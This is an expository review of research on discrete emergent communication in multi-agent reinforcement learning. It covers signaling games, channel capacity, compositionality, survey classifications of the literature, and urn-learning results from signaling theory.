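# Emergent communication in multi-agent reinforcement learning: what discrete language emergence means and how it has been studied

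## What discrete emergent language means

Emergent communication is a field of artificial intelligence research that studies how programs come to exchange information through a code that nobody designed. Researchers give two or more learning programs a task that none of them can do well alone, let them send signals to one another, and reward them for succeeding. The signals are meaningless at first but acquire meaning if training goes well. When the signals come from a fixed, finite set, as letters and words do, the result is often called discrete emergent language, though researchers disagree about how much such a code must have in common with English or Japanese to count as a language.

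The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest version of the problem, the signaling game, in 1969. Computer simulations of language emergence followed in the 1990s, mostly using small, partly hand-built programs. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) dates the current line of research to 2016 and 2017, when several groups began using deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error from reward, to study the question.

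### One symbol between two programs

*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes a game from 2017 that shows the basic arrangement. One program, the sender, receives two photographs, say of a dog and a car, with the car marked. It sends one symbol from a fixed list. A second program, the receiver, gets that symbol and the same two photographs in random order, and has to point to the car. If it does, both programs earn a reward. The photographs come from about 500 categories, and nobody tells either program what any symbol should mean.

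Each of these programs is an agent: it receives observations, chooses actions, and is trained to earn reward. An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation, and in this literature it is usually a neural network. Before training, the receiver is right about half the time by chance. If the sender happens to emit symbol 7 for the car and the receiver happens to point to the car, the reward makes both choices a little more likely next time. The process is fragile early on, because a sensible message earns nothing if the receiver misreads it, and the sender then becomes less likely to send it again. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) give this as a main reason why agents rarely find a working code by random exploration.

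The symbol is useful only because the receiver cannot see the mark. This condition is called partial observability, which means that no agent observes the whole state of the world. Foerster and colleagues say that agents have an incentive to communicate only when there are several of them and each observes only part of that state.

The general framework is the partially observable Markov game, which Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, define for $N$ agents. It has a set of states $S$ and, for each agent $i$, a set of actions $A_i$ and a set of observations $O_i$. A transition function yields the next state from the current state and everyone's actions. A reward function $r_i$ does the same for agent $i$'s reward, and a probability distribution picks the starting state. Agent $i$ never receives the state itself, only an observation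 correlated with it. Its policy $\pi_i(a \mid o)$ turns the observation $o$ into probabilities over actions $a$, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of

$$R_i = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_i^t,$$

the total reward up to time $T$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, when it is below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Communication is modeled by splitting each agent's action set into two disjoint parts, $A_i = A_i^e \cup A_i^m$. Environment actions, in $A_i^e$, directly affect the world and the rewards. Communication actions, in $A_i^m$, only change what the other agents observe at the next step. Lowe and colleagues allow for a fixed penalty per message but set it to zero in their experiments, which is known as cheap talk.

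In the photograph game, the sender has only communication actions, the receiver has only environment actions, and the game ends after one exchange. In richer games, the same agent can have both kinds of action. In *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2019), one agent is given a fruit and the other a pair of tools. On its turn, an agent either sends one of ten symbols or ends the game by picking a tool. Both agents earn a reward if the chosen tool is the better of the two for that fruit. Researchers call a setting like this situated because agents can act on the world as well as talk about it.

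### What a discrete channel can carry

In a discrete channel, a message is a finite sequence of symbols from a finite vocabulary $V$. If every message has exactly $L$ symbols, there are $|V|^L$ possible messages. With a vocabulary of ten symbols and three symbols per message, there are $10^3 = 1{,}000$ possible messages, so one message can carry at most $\log_2 1{,}000 \approx 9.97$ bits. Naming each of 64 objects takes $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits, so with the same vocabulary each message needs at least two symbols, which allow 100 possible messages.

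These figures are the most the agents could transmit. How much they do transmit depends on the task, which may require very little. Suppose there are the same 64 objects and one symbol per message, but the sender sees only the target and the receiver must choose between it and one other object drawn at random. If the sender sorts the objects into ten groups of six or seven and has one symbol for each group, the two candidates fall into the same group about 9% of the time. The receiver then guesses and is right in half of those cases, so the pair succeeds in about 96% of rounds without a name for any single object. In the photograph game the sender sees both pictures, which makes the task easier still. Lazaridou and Baroni observe that two symbols might be enough if the agents simply compared the brightness of the two images in some patch. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a symbol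 stands for a category such as "dog".

Whether a symbol corresponds to a word or to a letter depends on the design. Baroni (2020), in *Rat big, cat eaten! Ideas for a useful deep-agent protolanguage*, compares two options for agents that must keep naming new things. Designers can supply a vocabulary of perhaps 20,000 symbols, about as many words as an average English speaker knows, and let the agents take up unused symbols as needed. Or they can supply a small alphabet of meaningless units from which the agents build words, just as words in human languages consist of speech sounds. Linguists call this duality of patterning. Ten symbols in strings of five give 100,000 possible words. Baroni thinks the small alphabet is more promising, but it makes the messages harder to analyze. If an agent sends "baama" for a red triangle, "baa" may mean red and "ma" triangle, or the whole string may be a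 single name with no meaningful parts.

### Production and comprehension

A channel is a set of possible messages, and a language also needs rules for using them. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 181 publications, defines these rules as a pair of maps. Production maps an agent's inputs or internal meanings to messages, and comprehension maps messages to interpretations. Each agent has its own pair, and the definition does not require an agent's comprehension to invert another agent's production, or even its own production.

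Neither map has to be one-to-one. Production maps several inputs to the same message when there are more things to distinguish than messages, or when the task does not reward the distinction, as with the ten groups above. Comprehension can give several messages the same interpretation, making them synonyms, and a channel with 1,000 messages for 64 objects has plenty of room for this. Synonyms also arise on the sender's side, because policies are probabilistic and two pictures of the same thing are different inputs. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, had to deal with such synonyms when they showed trained senders 100 pictures of each arrangement of two shapes. Where a sender used several messages for one arrangement, the researchers kept only those that made up at least 15% of the total and treated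 the rest as outliers.

The symbol a sender uses for an object can also depend on context. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) built senders that score each symbol by how much better it fits the target than it fits the other objects in view. Production then takes the whole scene as input, so the same object can get different symbols depending on which other objects are present. A dictionary that pairs symbols with objects would misdescribe such a code even if the agents never made a mistake.

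### What "emergent" rules out

Lazaridou and Baroni call communication emergent when the symbols have no meaning and no rules of use before the simulation begins. This excludes protocols that an engineer writes by hand and training that shows the sender the correct message for each input. The definition allows rewarding the agents for choosing the right photograph, because the reward does not specify which symbol should have led to that choice.

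Boldt and Mortensen turned this idea into criteria for their review, which they meant to mark out a literature, not to lay down rules. The system must simulate individual agents with a channel between them, the communication must resemble human language in some way, and the form and content of the code must not be fixed in advance. A system that merely results from training on human text does not qualify, which excludes the abilities of pretrained language models. Discrete symbols are typical but not required. A continuous channel counts if its structure, or that of the resulting code, is itself under study. Some engineers use a broader definition. *SANEmerg* (2026), a framework for networks of AI agents, includes any learned convention that maps local observations to "discrete or continuous representations". Discrete emergent language is a narrower notion, a code over a finite vocabulary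 whose meanings arise through training.

Several designs are borderline cases. Some researchers add a language prior, using human language data to pull the agents' code toward English. Peters and colleagues count this work as part of the field but class it as language acquisition, separate from the evolution of a code from nothing. Gauthier and Mordatch (2016), in *A Paradigm for Situated and Goal-Driven Language Learning*, proposed that an agent learn an existing language from a partner that already speaks it, and they treated the invention of a new language as a different problem. Toquebiau and colleagues train each listener to imitate the symbol that its partner has just used. The listener has a target message to copy, but it comes from another agent whose code is also still forming, so no outsider has fixed any meanings.

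Even in the purest case, the designers choose the vocabulary size, the message length, the task, the network architecture and who talks to whom. Toquebiau and colleagues, who used 100 symbols throughout, list the fixed vocabulary among their limitations because its size determines how many codes the agents have to search through.

### Why discreteness matters, and how far

Lazaridou and Baroni give the main argument for a discrete channel. If the sender passes the receiver a vector of real numbers, the message works like the vectors passed between layers of a neural network, and the two agents in effect form a single large network. During training, error signals can pass from the receiver back through the message to the sender, and each agent has access to the other's internal states. Choosing among discrete symbols breaks that path. In the standard discrete setup, each agent learns only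 from the reward and treats the other as part of its environment, much as people have no access to one another's brains. Lazaridou and Baroni conclude that the discrete bottleneck is what makes such a simulation "genuinely 'multi-agent'". They add that a discrete code should be easier to connect to human languages, which are all built from discrete units.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it conflates whether the messages are discrete with whether the agents learn separately. The paper by Foerster and colleagues that introduced both standard methods shows that messages can be discrete even when the agents are not separate learners. In one method, the agents exchange real-valued messages during training, so error signals pass between them, and the system rounds each value to 0 or 1 only when the agents are deployed. The finished code is discrete, but the agents learned it as one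 connected network. The other method keeps messages discrete throughout, but one variant trains a single network and gives every agent a copy. Those agents are not separate learners either, although they never exchange error signals through the channel.

Toquebiau and colleagues therefore require what they call distributed cognition, as well as a discrete channel. Each agent has its own internal representations, which other agents can't inspect, and no central controller coordinates the agents. They share only the symbols and whether each round succeeded. This requirement better describes what Lazaridou and Baroni want from discreteness, and many experiments with discrete channels don't meet it.

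There is also evidence that discreteness can arise without anyone imposing it. In *On the Spontaneous Emergence of Discrete and Compositional Signals*, Lan, Chemla and Steinert-Threlkeld (2020) let a sender transmit a point on a plane, given by two real numbers, to tell a receiver which object to choose from a set: the largest, the smallest, the darkest and so on. After training, the points formed clusters, one for each instruction, and in seven of eight settings an automatic clustering method recovered them almost perfectly. In most settings the receiver also did about as well with artificial messages, made by averaging ten points from a cluster, as with real ones. Hearers similarly sort the continuously varying sound of speech into distinct units. However, the content in this game was already discrete, because there were exactly ten instructions to convey. The result therefore does not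 show that agents would divide a continuous range, such as shades of color, into separate signals.

### Communication, a shared code, and structure

Reports of success in this field often blend three claims: that the agents communicate, that they share one code, and that the code is structured like a language. Each claim needs different evidence, and experiments have found agents for which one claim is true but the next is not.

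Lowe and colleagues count a message as communication only if it correlates with what its sender observes or intends and changes what another agent believes or does. They trained agents in simple matrix games and found a case where messages carried information about the sender's next action but had no effect on the other agent. Someone who looked only at the messages would have mistaken them for communication.

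Bouchacourt and Baroni's fruit-and-tools agents pass this test. In the version without memory, agents with a blocked channel chose the better tool in 84.8% of games, because some tools are good for most fruits. With a working channel, they chose it in 96.9% of games, and in 88% each agent sent at least one message that measurably changed the other's next move. But the agents did not settle on a common code. Each had its own idiolect, which its partner learned to follow. The symbols for the same meaning differed depending on which agent held the fruit and which held the tools, even though both agents had the same architecture and took both roles at random.

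Toquebiau and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. They trained populations of ten agents on photographs of faces until 95% of rounds succeeded. Where every agent both spoke and listened, two agents describing the same scene chose the same symbol 74% of the time. Where half the agents only spoke and half only listened, two speakers chose the same symbol 16% of the time, and the listeners had learned each speaker's private code instead. Both populations were equally successful at the task. In the most common design, which has one permanent sender and one permanent receiver, the question of whether agents use the same symbols hardly arises because only one agent produces messages. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) criticizes most studies for accepting successful coordination without checking whether agents interpret messages alike.

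The language-like structure that researchers look for most often is compositionality, where the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts and how they combine. The code in Toquebiau's populations could not be compositional, however widely the agents shared it, because every message was a single symbol. Longer messages make compositionality possible but don't make it likely. Suppose that the 64 objects come in four colors, four shapes and four sizes, and that messages have three positions and ten symbols. There are about $10^{191}$ ways to give each object its own message, and all of them earn full reward. Fewer than $10^{12}$ of them use one position for color, one for shape and one for size. These counts show that reward for naming the objects does not favor an orderly code, but they don't predict which code agents will learn, because training does not draw codes at random.

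*Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) found no correlation between how compositional a code was and how well it handled unseen combinations, such as a blue triangle after blue squares and red triangles. Some agents named new objects successfully using codes too tangled for the researchers to decipher. However, new agents learned compositional codes more easily.

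### Language as use and language as structure

Whether a useful code with no visible structure counts as a language depends on how one defines language. On the functional view, a language is whatever agents can use to reach their goals. Gauthier and Mordatch adopt what they call a utilitarian definition, in which language is one tool among several and an agent understands language if it can use it to get things done. They fault standard language-processing benchmarks for "reifying language as an end in itself", and instead judge an agent by its success at tasks in its environment. The lecture notes *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) summarize the functional view as "Language is a function of communication." Adherents often trace this view to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that words get their meaning from what people do with them.

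On the structural view, a code without the right internal organization is signaling, which is common in nature, rather than language, which is unique to humans. LaCroix (2019), in *Biology and Compositionality*, reports that most researchers on language origins and emergent communication distinguish the two by compositionality or a related property such as complex syntax. On this view, a flawless ten-symbol code for ten objects is signaling, like a set of alarm calls, and the interesting question is how grammar could develop from it.

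LaCroix describes this view but rejects compositionality as the target. He argues that if language evolved gradually, simpler forms of compositional signaling should appear in related species, but apart from disputed findings in a few African monkey species, they do not. He proposes that researchers instead study reflexivity, the capacity of agents to use their existing signals to shape the signals they develop next. His argument is about biological descent, and he says it applies if machine learning is to take its cues from biology. An engineer who wants agents to describe new objects in a readable way can still care about compositionality, even if other species lack it.

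Each view has a practical weakness. Task success, the functional measure, can rise for reasons other than communication, and it does not distinguish a shared code from a collection of private ones. The structural view needs a list of the features that make a code a language, and Boldt and Mortensen note that linguists have not agreed on one. Baroni's proposal lies between the two. He starts with the structure that would be useful soonest to agents such as household robots that must tell one another what is in the refrigerator: sorting noisy perceptions into categories, coining words for new things, and joining a thing to a property, as in "apple eaten". He leaves abstract concepts, subordinate clauses and verb endings for later. By this standard, the field had made a start when *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) reviewed it. Agents had repeatedly learned to map discrete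 signals to objects without a central authority, but moving from there to structured systems was still the hard part.

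## How surveys classify the research

A literature survey describes what researchers have built and measured. It can show that nearly everyone used the same kind of game, or that nobody tried a certain combination of conditions, but it can't show what agents would do under those conditions. The survey by Peters and colleagues is a good place to start because its categories cover most of the choices a researcher makes when designing an experiment.

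### A corpus of 181 papers

Peters and colleagues posted their survey in 2024 and published it in 2025. On 17 June 2024 they searched six databases for phrases such as "emergent language" and "emergent communication". The searches returned 613 results, covering 516 different papers, and the references in those papers led to 23 more. Of these 539 papers, the team discarded 327 as off topic, many of them about radio and 5G networks, and set aside another 31 as only partly relevant, which left 181. The team followed PRISMA, a standard procedure for reporting systematic reviews, and printed the search terms, so others can repeat the search except in one database with a limited search function, where the team picked suitable papers by hand from the first 50 entries.

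The yearly number of publications peaks at 41 in 2020 and then falls. Peters and colleagues offer three tentative explanations, none of which they tested: there had been no recent workshops on the topic, large language models may have drawn researchers away, and some recent papers may not have been openly available yet. Language models are unlikely to explain the start of the decline, because interest in them surged mostly after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The 2024 figure covers less than half a year, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

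The table below shows how many papers Peters and colleagues list under each design choice. A paper can appear under several options, and not every paper appears in every classification. The rows on agents, rewards, roles and recipients cover 158 papers, the row on message length 159, and the row on priors 161.

| Design choice | Papers under each option |
|---|---|
| Number of agents | two: 108; population: 59; one: 6 |
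| Rewards | cooperative: 154; mixed: 8; competitive: 1 |
| Roles | fixed: 106; exchangeable: 55 |
| Recipients | targeted: 139; broadcast: 30 |
| Game | referential: 86; grid world: 45; reconstruction: 32; question-answer: 10; continuous world: 10; other: 17 |
| Message length | fixed: 111; variable: 46; both: 2 |
| Language prior | none: 130; human language: 24; both: 7 |

### Agents, rewards and roles

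About two-thirds of the classified papers study two agents, like the sender and receiver in the photograph game. Over a third study a larger group (a population), such as the ten agents that Toquebiau and colleagues trained on faces. In the few single-agent papers, researchers typically train an interface between a person and a machine or adjust an existing model. Populations need more computing power, but researchers can't use a pair to test whether a convention would spread through a group or whether a newcomer could learn it.

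Boldt and Mortensen raise a harder problem with experiments that keep the same agents throughout. Ren and colleagues found in 2020 that when each generation of agents learns the code imperfectly from the one before, the code tends to become compositional, even without any other bias in the agents. Earlier work with mathematical models and human subjects had suggested the same. Yet many studies of compositionality keep the population fixed and look for other causes, such as neural network size or how agents perceive objects. Boldt and Mortensen think turnover among agents could outweigh those causes, which puts the studies' results in doubt. Compositional codes may have several causes, so this criticism does not make the studies wrong, but experiments with a fixed group can't show how much a given cause would matter once newcomers had to learn the code.

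Nearly all the papers use cooperative rewards, so that all agents gain or lose together, as in the photograph game. In a mixed or semi-cooperative setting, agents have individual interests alongside a common one, like two negotiators who both want a deal but value the goods differently. In a fully competitive setting, one agent's gain is the other's loss. Peters and colleagues think competitive studies are rare because deception is the only strategy that benefits an agent in such settings, so a code is unlikely to form. They also suggest that some competition might be vital for a robust code, because agents would have to learn to use and detect lies. A purely cooperative experiment can't test this, since its agents may avoid misleading one another only because they have nothing to gain by it.

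Roles are fixed when one agent always sends and the other always receives, and exchangeable when agents do both, as in the fruit-and-tools game. Peters and colleagues (2024) call the second arrangement symmetric. A study with fixed roles can't show whether an agent would understand its own messages if another agent sent them. The survey's rationale for symmetry is confusing. Peters and colleagues first write that messages risk turning into mere orders unless agents treat them like other observations, but in a later discussion of how to measure listening, they write that the risk arises if agents do treat them that way. A simpler reason to prefer exchangeable roles is that people both speak and listen, so a model of human conversation should allow for both.

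Targeted messages go to a particular recipient, as when one robot asks another to open a door, while broadcast messages go to everyone, as when a robot announces its position to its team. Targeted messages are far more common in the table, mostly because two-thirds of the papers have only two agents, and a sender with one partner has nobody else to address. The split is much closer among the population studies, with 40 targeted and 30 broadcast, including 11 that use both. When every message goes to the whole group, researchers can't observe whether agents learn whom to tell, but sending messages to one partner at a time may lead pairs to develop private codes.

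### Games and messages

In a referential game, the receiver must pick the sender's target from several candidates, using only the message. The photograph game is a referential game, and close to half the papers in the corpus use games of this type. In a reconstruction game, the receiver has no candidates to choose from and might instead have to output the color, shape and size of an object it never sees. A high score in a referential game shows only that the messages helped rule out the other candidates. A reconstruction game rewards a full description, but it can't show whether agents adapt their messages to the alternatives present, as people do when they say "the red one" to pick out the only red object.

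In question-answer games, agents exchange information over several turns. For example, one agent may ask about an object's color and then its shape before naming the object. Researchers can use these games to study dialogue, but success depends on both good questions and good answers, so they cannot tell from a low score which of the two went wrong.

Grid-world games take place on a simplified two-dimensional board, where simulated cars might warn each other at a junction or robots might plan routes through a warehouse. Continuous-world games let positions and movements vary smoothly, as when robots steer around a room. Peters and colleagues expect these games to bring agents closer to real-world use but make learning harder, because the agents must learn movement and communication together. The remaining category includes games defined by a table of payoffs and games such as Werewolf, in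 which players try to identify who is lying.

In these richer worlds, it is harder to tell what the messages contributed. If agents can only move left or right, they may learn to predict each other and coordinate without communicating. Peters and colleagues add that adding a communication channel usually enlarges the agents' neural networks, so a higher reward may come from the extra capacity. They also describe the 45 grid-world papers as varying widely in their maps, goals and limits on what agents can see, and recommend that the field agree on a standard set of games. Until it does, comparing two grid-world scores is weak evidence of which training method is better.

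Message length is fixed if every message has, say, exactly three symbols, and variable if the sender can stop earlier. About 70% of the papers use a fixed length. This makes it impossible to test whether agents would give shorter messages to common meanings, as human languages tend to do. Variable length allows that test, but Peters and colleagues note that agents have no incentive to be concise unless they are penalized for the messages they send.

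The last distinction in the table separates evolution, which has no language prior, from acquisition, which has one. Some researchers introduce a prior by giving the agents examples of correct usage, such as human-written picture captions. Others penalize the agents when the statistics of their messages move too far from those of human language. In ten papers, the agents' vocabulary includes words from a human language. Peters and colleagues object that this leaves the agents no chance to form their own words. They also count training across generations as evolution, even though older agents teach younger ones, because nobody designed the code that is passed on.

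About four-fifths of the papers use no prior. When agents develop a human-like feature without one, researchers can look for its cause in the task, the training or the network, whereas agents with a prior may simply have copied the feature from it. But people often can't read codes that develop without a prior, which is a problem if the aim is for people to talk with the agents. Peters and colleagues call this the "Evolution-Acquisition Dilemma": agents need freedom to develop a code that suits their own needs, but people need that code to resemble human language.

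### Gaps in the literature

The corpus contains one study of a fully competitive setting. Only two papers examine syntax, the rules for ordering and combining words, compared with 98 on the meaning of messages and 29 on word forms and vocabulary. Ueda and colleagues inferred a grammar from pairs of messages and meanings, while van der Wal and colleagues inferred one without the paired meanings. According to Peters and colleagues, no later paper adopted either approach. Another 23 papers discuss how agents use messages in context, and only one of these is about efficiency.

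Combining the categories reveals more gaps. Only three of the 158 papers study populations of agents with mixed rewards, exchangeable roles and targeted messages, though all four conditions are common in human conversation. Peters, the survey's first author, made this combination the focus of a doctoral project, outlined the following year in *Humanlike Emergent Language in Multi-Agent Systems* (Peters, 2025).

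The number of papers on a topic does not by itself show how important the topic is or whether a gap matters. Few papers study syntax, partly because some experiments allow only one symbol per message, which rules it out. Competitive experiments may be few because researchers expect them to fail. Referential games may be popular more because they are simple and inexpensive to run than because of what they reveal about language. A count also gives a short workshop paper the same weight as a large study.

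The categories overlap too. The only study listed as competitive also appears under cooperative and mixed rewards, so competition is just one of the conditions it includes. Peters and colleagues define a survey so broadly that their list of 19 earlier surveys includes the paper by Lowe and colleagues, which reported its own experiments.

The search also affects which papers the survey covers. Of the 613 hits, 481 came from arXiv, a preprint archive that computer scientists use more than linguists do. The 2016 paper by Foerster and colleagues, which introduced the two standard training methods described earlier, is in the survey's bibliography but not in its classifications of settings, message length and priors. All three classifications include CommNet, a system from the same year whose agents exchange real numbers instead of discrete symbols. Neither paper has "emergent" in its title. The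 selection is therefore somewhat accidental for a survey of discrete emergent language, and small differences between its totals mean little. Large differences, such as 154 cooperative papers against one competitive paper, would remain even if many papers had been wrongly included or left out.

Peters and colleagues also left out ideas that nobody had yet found a way to measure, such as reflexivity, LaCroix's alternative to compositionality. They disclosed this choice, but it makes gaps in their tables a better guide to neglected measurements than to neglected ideas.

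### Goals, engineering and the five Ws

Boldt and Mortensen sort the literature by its goals. Research with internal goals tries to improve the method itself, through better measures, theory or software. Task-driven applications solve an engineering problem, such as producing artificial text to train language software, coordinating machines or making a neural network's decisions easier to explain. Knowledge-driven applications address scientific questions about how human language began, changes or is learned by children. The same referential game can serve all three purposes, with a different standard of success for each. Researchers can use it to test a new measure, to generate training data or to test a hypothesis about how children learn words.

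Sorting the research this way exposes a gap that a list of experimental settings would miss. Boldt and Mortensen found many attempts to make one feature of a code more human-like, but no attempts to recreate human language as a whole. They suspect that working on one feature at a time has limits, because language may depend on interactions among features that disappear when researchers isolate them. They concede that single features are more manageable to study, and that fully recreating human language may be impossible even in principle.

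In *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), Brandizzi reviewed 73 publications and grouped their common features under game environment, learning method, type of interaction and theory of mind (the ability to reason about what others know or want). Brandizzi defines the field as learning to communicate through interaction in order to solve collaborative tasks. Read strictly, that definition excludes fully competitive settings.

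Engineers ask different questions when their main goal is to improve how a team of agents performs. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication*, by Zhu and colleagues, proposes nine dimensions for comparing systems, including the limits on the channel, who receives messages, how a receiver combines several messages, where the result enters its neural network and how the agents train. None of the nine concerns whether the messages form a language. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly compares methods that send explicit messages, coordinate implicitly, or rely on attention (learned weights that determine which information matters), a network of links between agents, or a hierarchy of roles. It finds no single best method, since the choice depends on the environment, the available computing power and the task's demands. By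 these standards, an unreadable code is a success if it improves teamwork, even though someone studying the origin of grammar may learn nothing from it.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication*, try to bring these literatures together by asking who communicates with whom, what they communicate, when and why. They place emergent language between two other approaches. In the earlier one, agents learn protocols purely to earn more reward, and these protocols tend to be hard to interpret and to work only for the task and team that produced them. Emergent language researchers responded by making communication itself the object of study, often with discrete symbols, but their approach usually requires training from scratch, careful environment design and a great deal of interaction. The later approach uses agents built on language models, which already share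 a human language and can cooperate with little or no further training.

This sequence is useful for comparing what each approach offers, but the history was less orderly. Chen and colleagues cite the 2016 paper by Foerster and colleagues both as an early learned protocol and as an early example of discrete emergent communication, so the first two approaches partly share an origin. They also say that the later approaches did not replace the earlier ones. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) covers only agents that invent a compositional language without pretraining. It organizes the work by experimental approach, by the biases built into agents and by how results are measured.

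Language models are also the subject on which the survey by Peters and colleagues is most out of date. To explain why agents should develop their own languages, they quoted papers that called language models' reasoning "fragile" and their decision-making weak. Those judgments describe models available up to about 2024 and no longer fairly describe the best ones. By early 2026, Chen and colleagues were citing language models' strong reasoning and broad knowledge of the world as reasons to build teams of agents on them.

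Peters and colleagues' second argument does not depend on how well a model reasons. They held that a model trained on text learns to imitate language without experiencing what communication is for, while agents in a shared environment learn to communicate because it helps them. The evidence that this leads to a difference in understanding was thin, and counting papers can't provide more. But Chen and colleagues list weak grounding, meaning a loose connection between words and the agents' environment, among the main limitations of systems built on language models. Peters and colleagues suggested combining the two approaches by starting with a language model and refining how it communicates through interaction with other agents.

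## What signaling theory predicts

Signaling theory can predict what agents will do in games that nobody has run, if the games are simple enough to solve on paper. Its central model is the signaling game, which Lewis introduced in *Convention* (1969) to defend the idea that words get their meanings by convention. The philosopher W. V. Quine and others had doubted that convention could explain how language began, because people normally settle on a convention by agreeing to it, and they need a language to agree. Lewis replied that a convention needs no agreement if each person does best by following it whenever the others do.

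### Two states and two signals

In Lewis's game, nature picks a state of the world at random, and only the sender sees it. The sender then sends a signal, here a one-symbol message, and the receiver chooses an act. Exactly one act is right for each state. Both players earn 1 if the receiver chooses the right act and 0 otherwise, so their interests are identical.

Suppose there are two equally likely states, two signals (A and B) and two acts, with act 1 right for state 1 and act 2 right for state 2. A pure strategy is a rule that leaves nothing to chance. The sender has four of them, and so does the receiver. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, gives the average payoff for each of the 16 pairs:

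| Sender's rule | A → act 1, B → act 2 | A → act 2, B → act 1 | Always act 1 | Always act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 → A, state 2 → B | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| State 1 → B, state 2 → A | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Two pairs of strategies always succeed, and Lewis called these signaling systems. They differ only in which signal goes with which state, and neither is better, so the meaning of a signal in this game is purely conventional. In 12 other pairs, at least one player ignores what it sees, so the receiver is right half the time.

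In the remaining two pairs, the sender distinguishes the states but the receiver reads the signals backwards, so the agents always fail. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, measures the information in a signal by how much it changes the probabilities of the states and of the acts. By that measure, the two failing pairs carry as much information as the signaling systems do. They would also pass Lowe and colleagues' proposed test, since the messages depend on what the sender observes and change what the receiver does. Researchers who use such measures therefore also need to check whether the agents succeed.

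A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Both signaling systems are equilibria, but so are the four pairs in which the sender always sends the same signal and the receiver always chooses the same act. Game theorists call these pooling equilibria. Suppose the sender always sends A and the receiver always chooses act 1. If the sender starts sending B in state 2, the receiver still chooses act 1. If only the receiver changes, answering B with act 2, the payoff stays the same because the sender never sends B. The players would have to make both changes at once to gain, which would double their payoff.

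However, neither player in a pooling pair loses by changing first. The receiver could drift into answering B with act 2, and the sender would then gain by using B. In a signaling system, any change by one player alone lowers the payoff. Equilibria with this property are called strict, and Huttegger shows that with equal numbers of states, signals and acts, the strict equilibria in pure strategies are exactly the signaling systems.

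That helps explain why a code lasts once players have it, but not how they get it. Lewis suggested that one code might stand out as the obvious choice. Someone who finds quicksand, for example, could warn others by planting a scarecrow in it up to the chest. Huttegger objects that passers-by must already understand that the scarecrow stands for a person in danger, which is the kind of understanding the theory was supposed to explain. Skyrms instead dropped the assumption that players are clever and asked whether trial and error, or natural selection, would be enough to produce a code.

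### Learning with urns

Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009), in *Learning to signal*, answered this question for the two-state game with a very simple learning rule. The sender has an urn for each state, and each urn starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, and each starts with one ball for act 1 and one for act 2. Every round has the same steps:

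1. Nature picks the state by flipping a fair coin.
2. The sender draws a ball from the urn for that state and sends the signal marked on it.
3. The receiver draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs the act marked on it.
4. Both players put their balls back. If the act was right, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn it used. If the act was wrong, the urns stay as they were.

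Suppose that in the first round the state is 2, the sender draws A, and the receiver draws act 2. The sender's urn for state 2 now holds two A balls and one B ball, and the receiver's urn for A holds two balls for act 2 and one for act 1. The chance of success in state 2 rises from 50% to about 61%. In state 1 it falls to about 42%, because A now tends to produce act 2. But a success in state 1 is now more likely to come through B (probability 1/4) than through A (1/6), so B is more likely to gain a ball there. One successful round has pushed both states toward the same code, with A for state 2 and B for state 1, even though the overall success rate has risen only to 51.4%.

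Argiento and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, the players' success rate approaches 100%, and that each of the two codes emerges with probability 1/2. Their proof tracks the makeup of the sender's urns. Let $x_{1A}$ be the number of A balls in the urn for state 1 as a share of all the sender's balls, and define the other shares in the same way. The key quantity is

$$Q = x_{1A}x_{2B} - x_{1B}x_{2A}.$$

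$Q$ is zero when both urns contain the same mix of signals, so that a signal carries no information about the state. It is positive when the sender tends to send A in state 1 and B in state 2, and negative when the sender tends to do the reverse. In the example above, $Q$ went from 0 to −0.04. On average, further learning pushes $Q$ further from zero in the same direction. Pooling is therefore unstable, and the random draws keep the players from staying there forever.

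The theorem assumes two equally likely states, two signals, two acts, and players who learn only from successes and never forget them. The players can start with any positive number of balls of each kind, though the two codes may then not be equally likely. The theorem also describes only the long run. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) ran the same scheme a thousand times. Three runs still had a success rate below 80% after a million rounds, though all three eventually approached a signaling system.

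### Three or more states

With three states, three signals and three acts, learners can get stuck in a pattern called partial pooling. In one of Barrett's runs, the sender used two signals as synonyms for state A, sending one about 56% of the time and the other about 44%. It used the remaining signal for both B and C, which the receiver took to mean B 62% of the time and C 38% of the time. Rounds with state A nearly always succeeded, while rounds with B or C succeeded about half the time, for an overall success rate of 2/3.

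Using one of A's two signals for C would fix this, but the receiver answers both with act A, so a sender that tries one of them in state C fails and adds no ball. The receiver has no reason to change its response, because those signals arrive only when the state is A.

Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, worked out which codes urn learners can end up with for any number of states and signals, assuming equally likely states and one right act for each. Linking each state to every signal that the sender keeps using for it sorts the states and signals into connected groups. They proved that learning can end, with positive probability, in any code where every state and every signal has at least one link and each group contains only one state or only one signal. In such a code, one state may have several synonyms, and several states may share one signal,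 but no group may combine the two.

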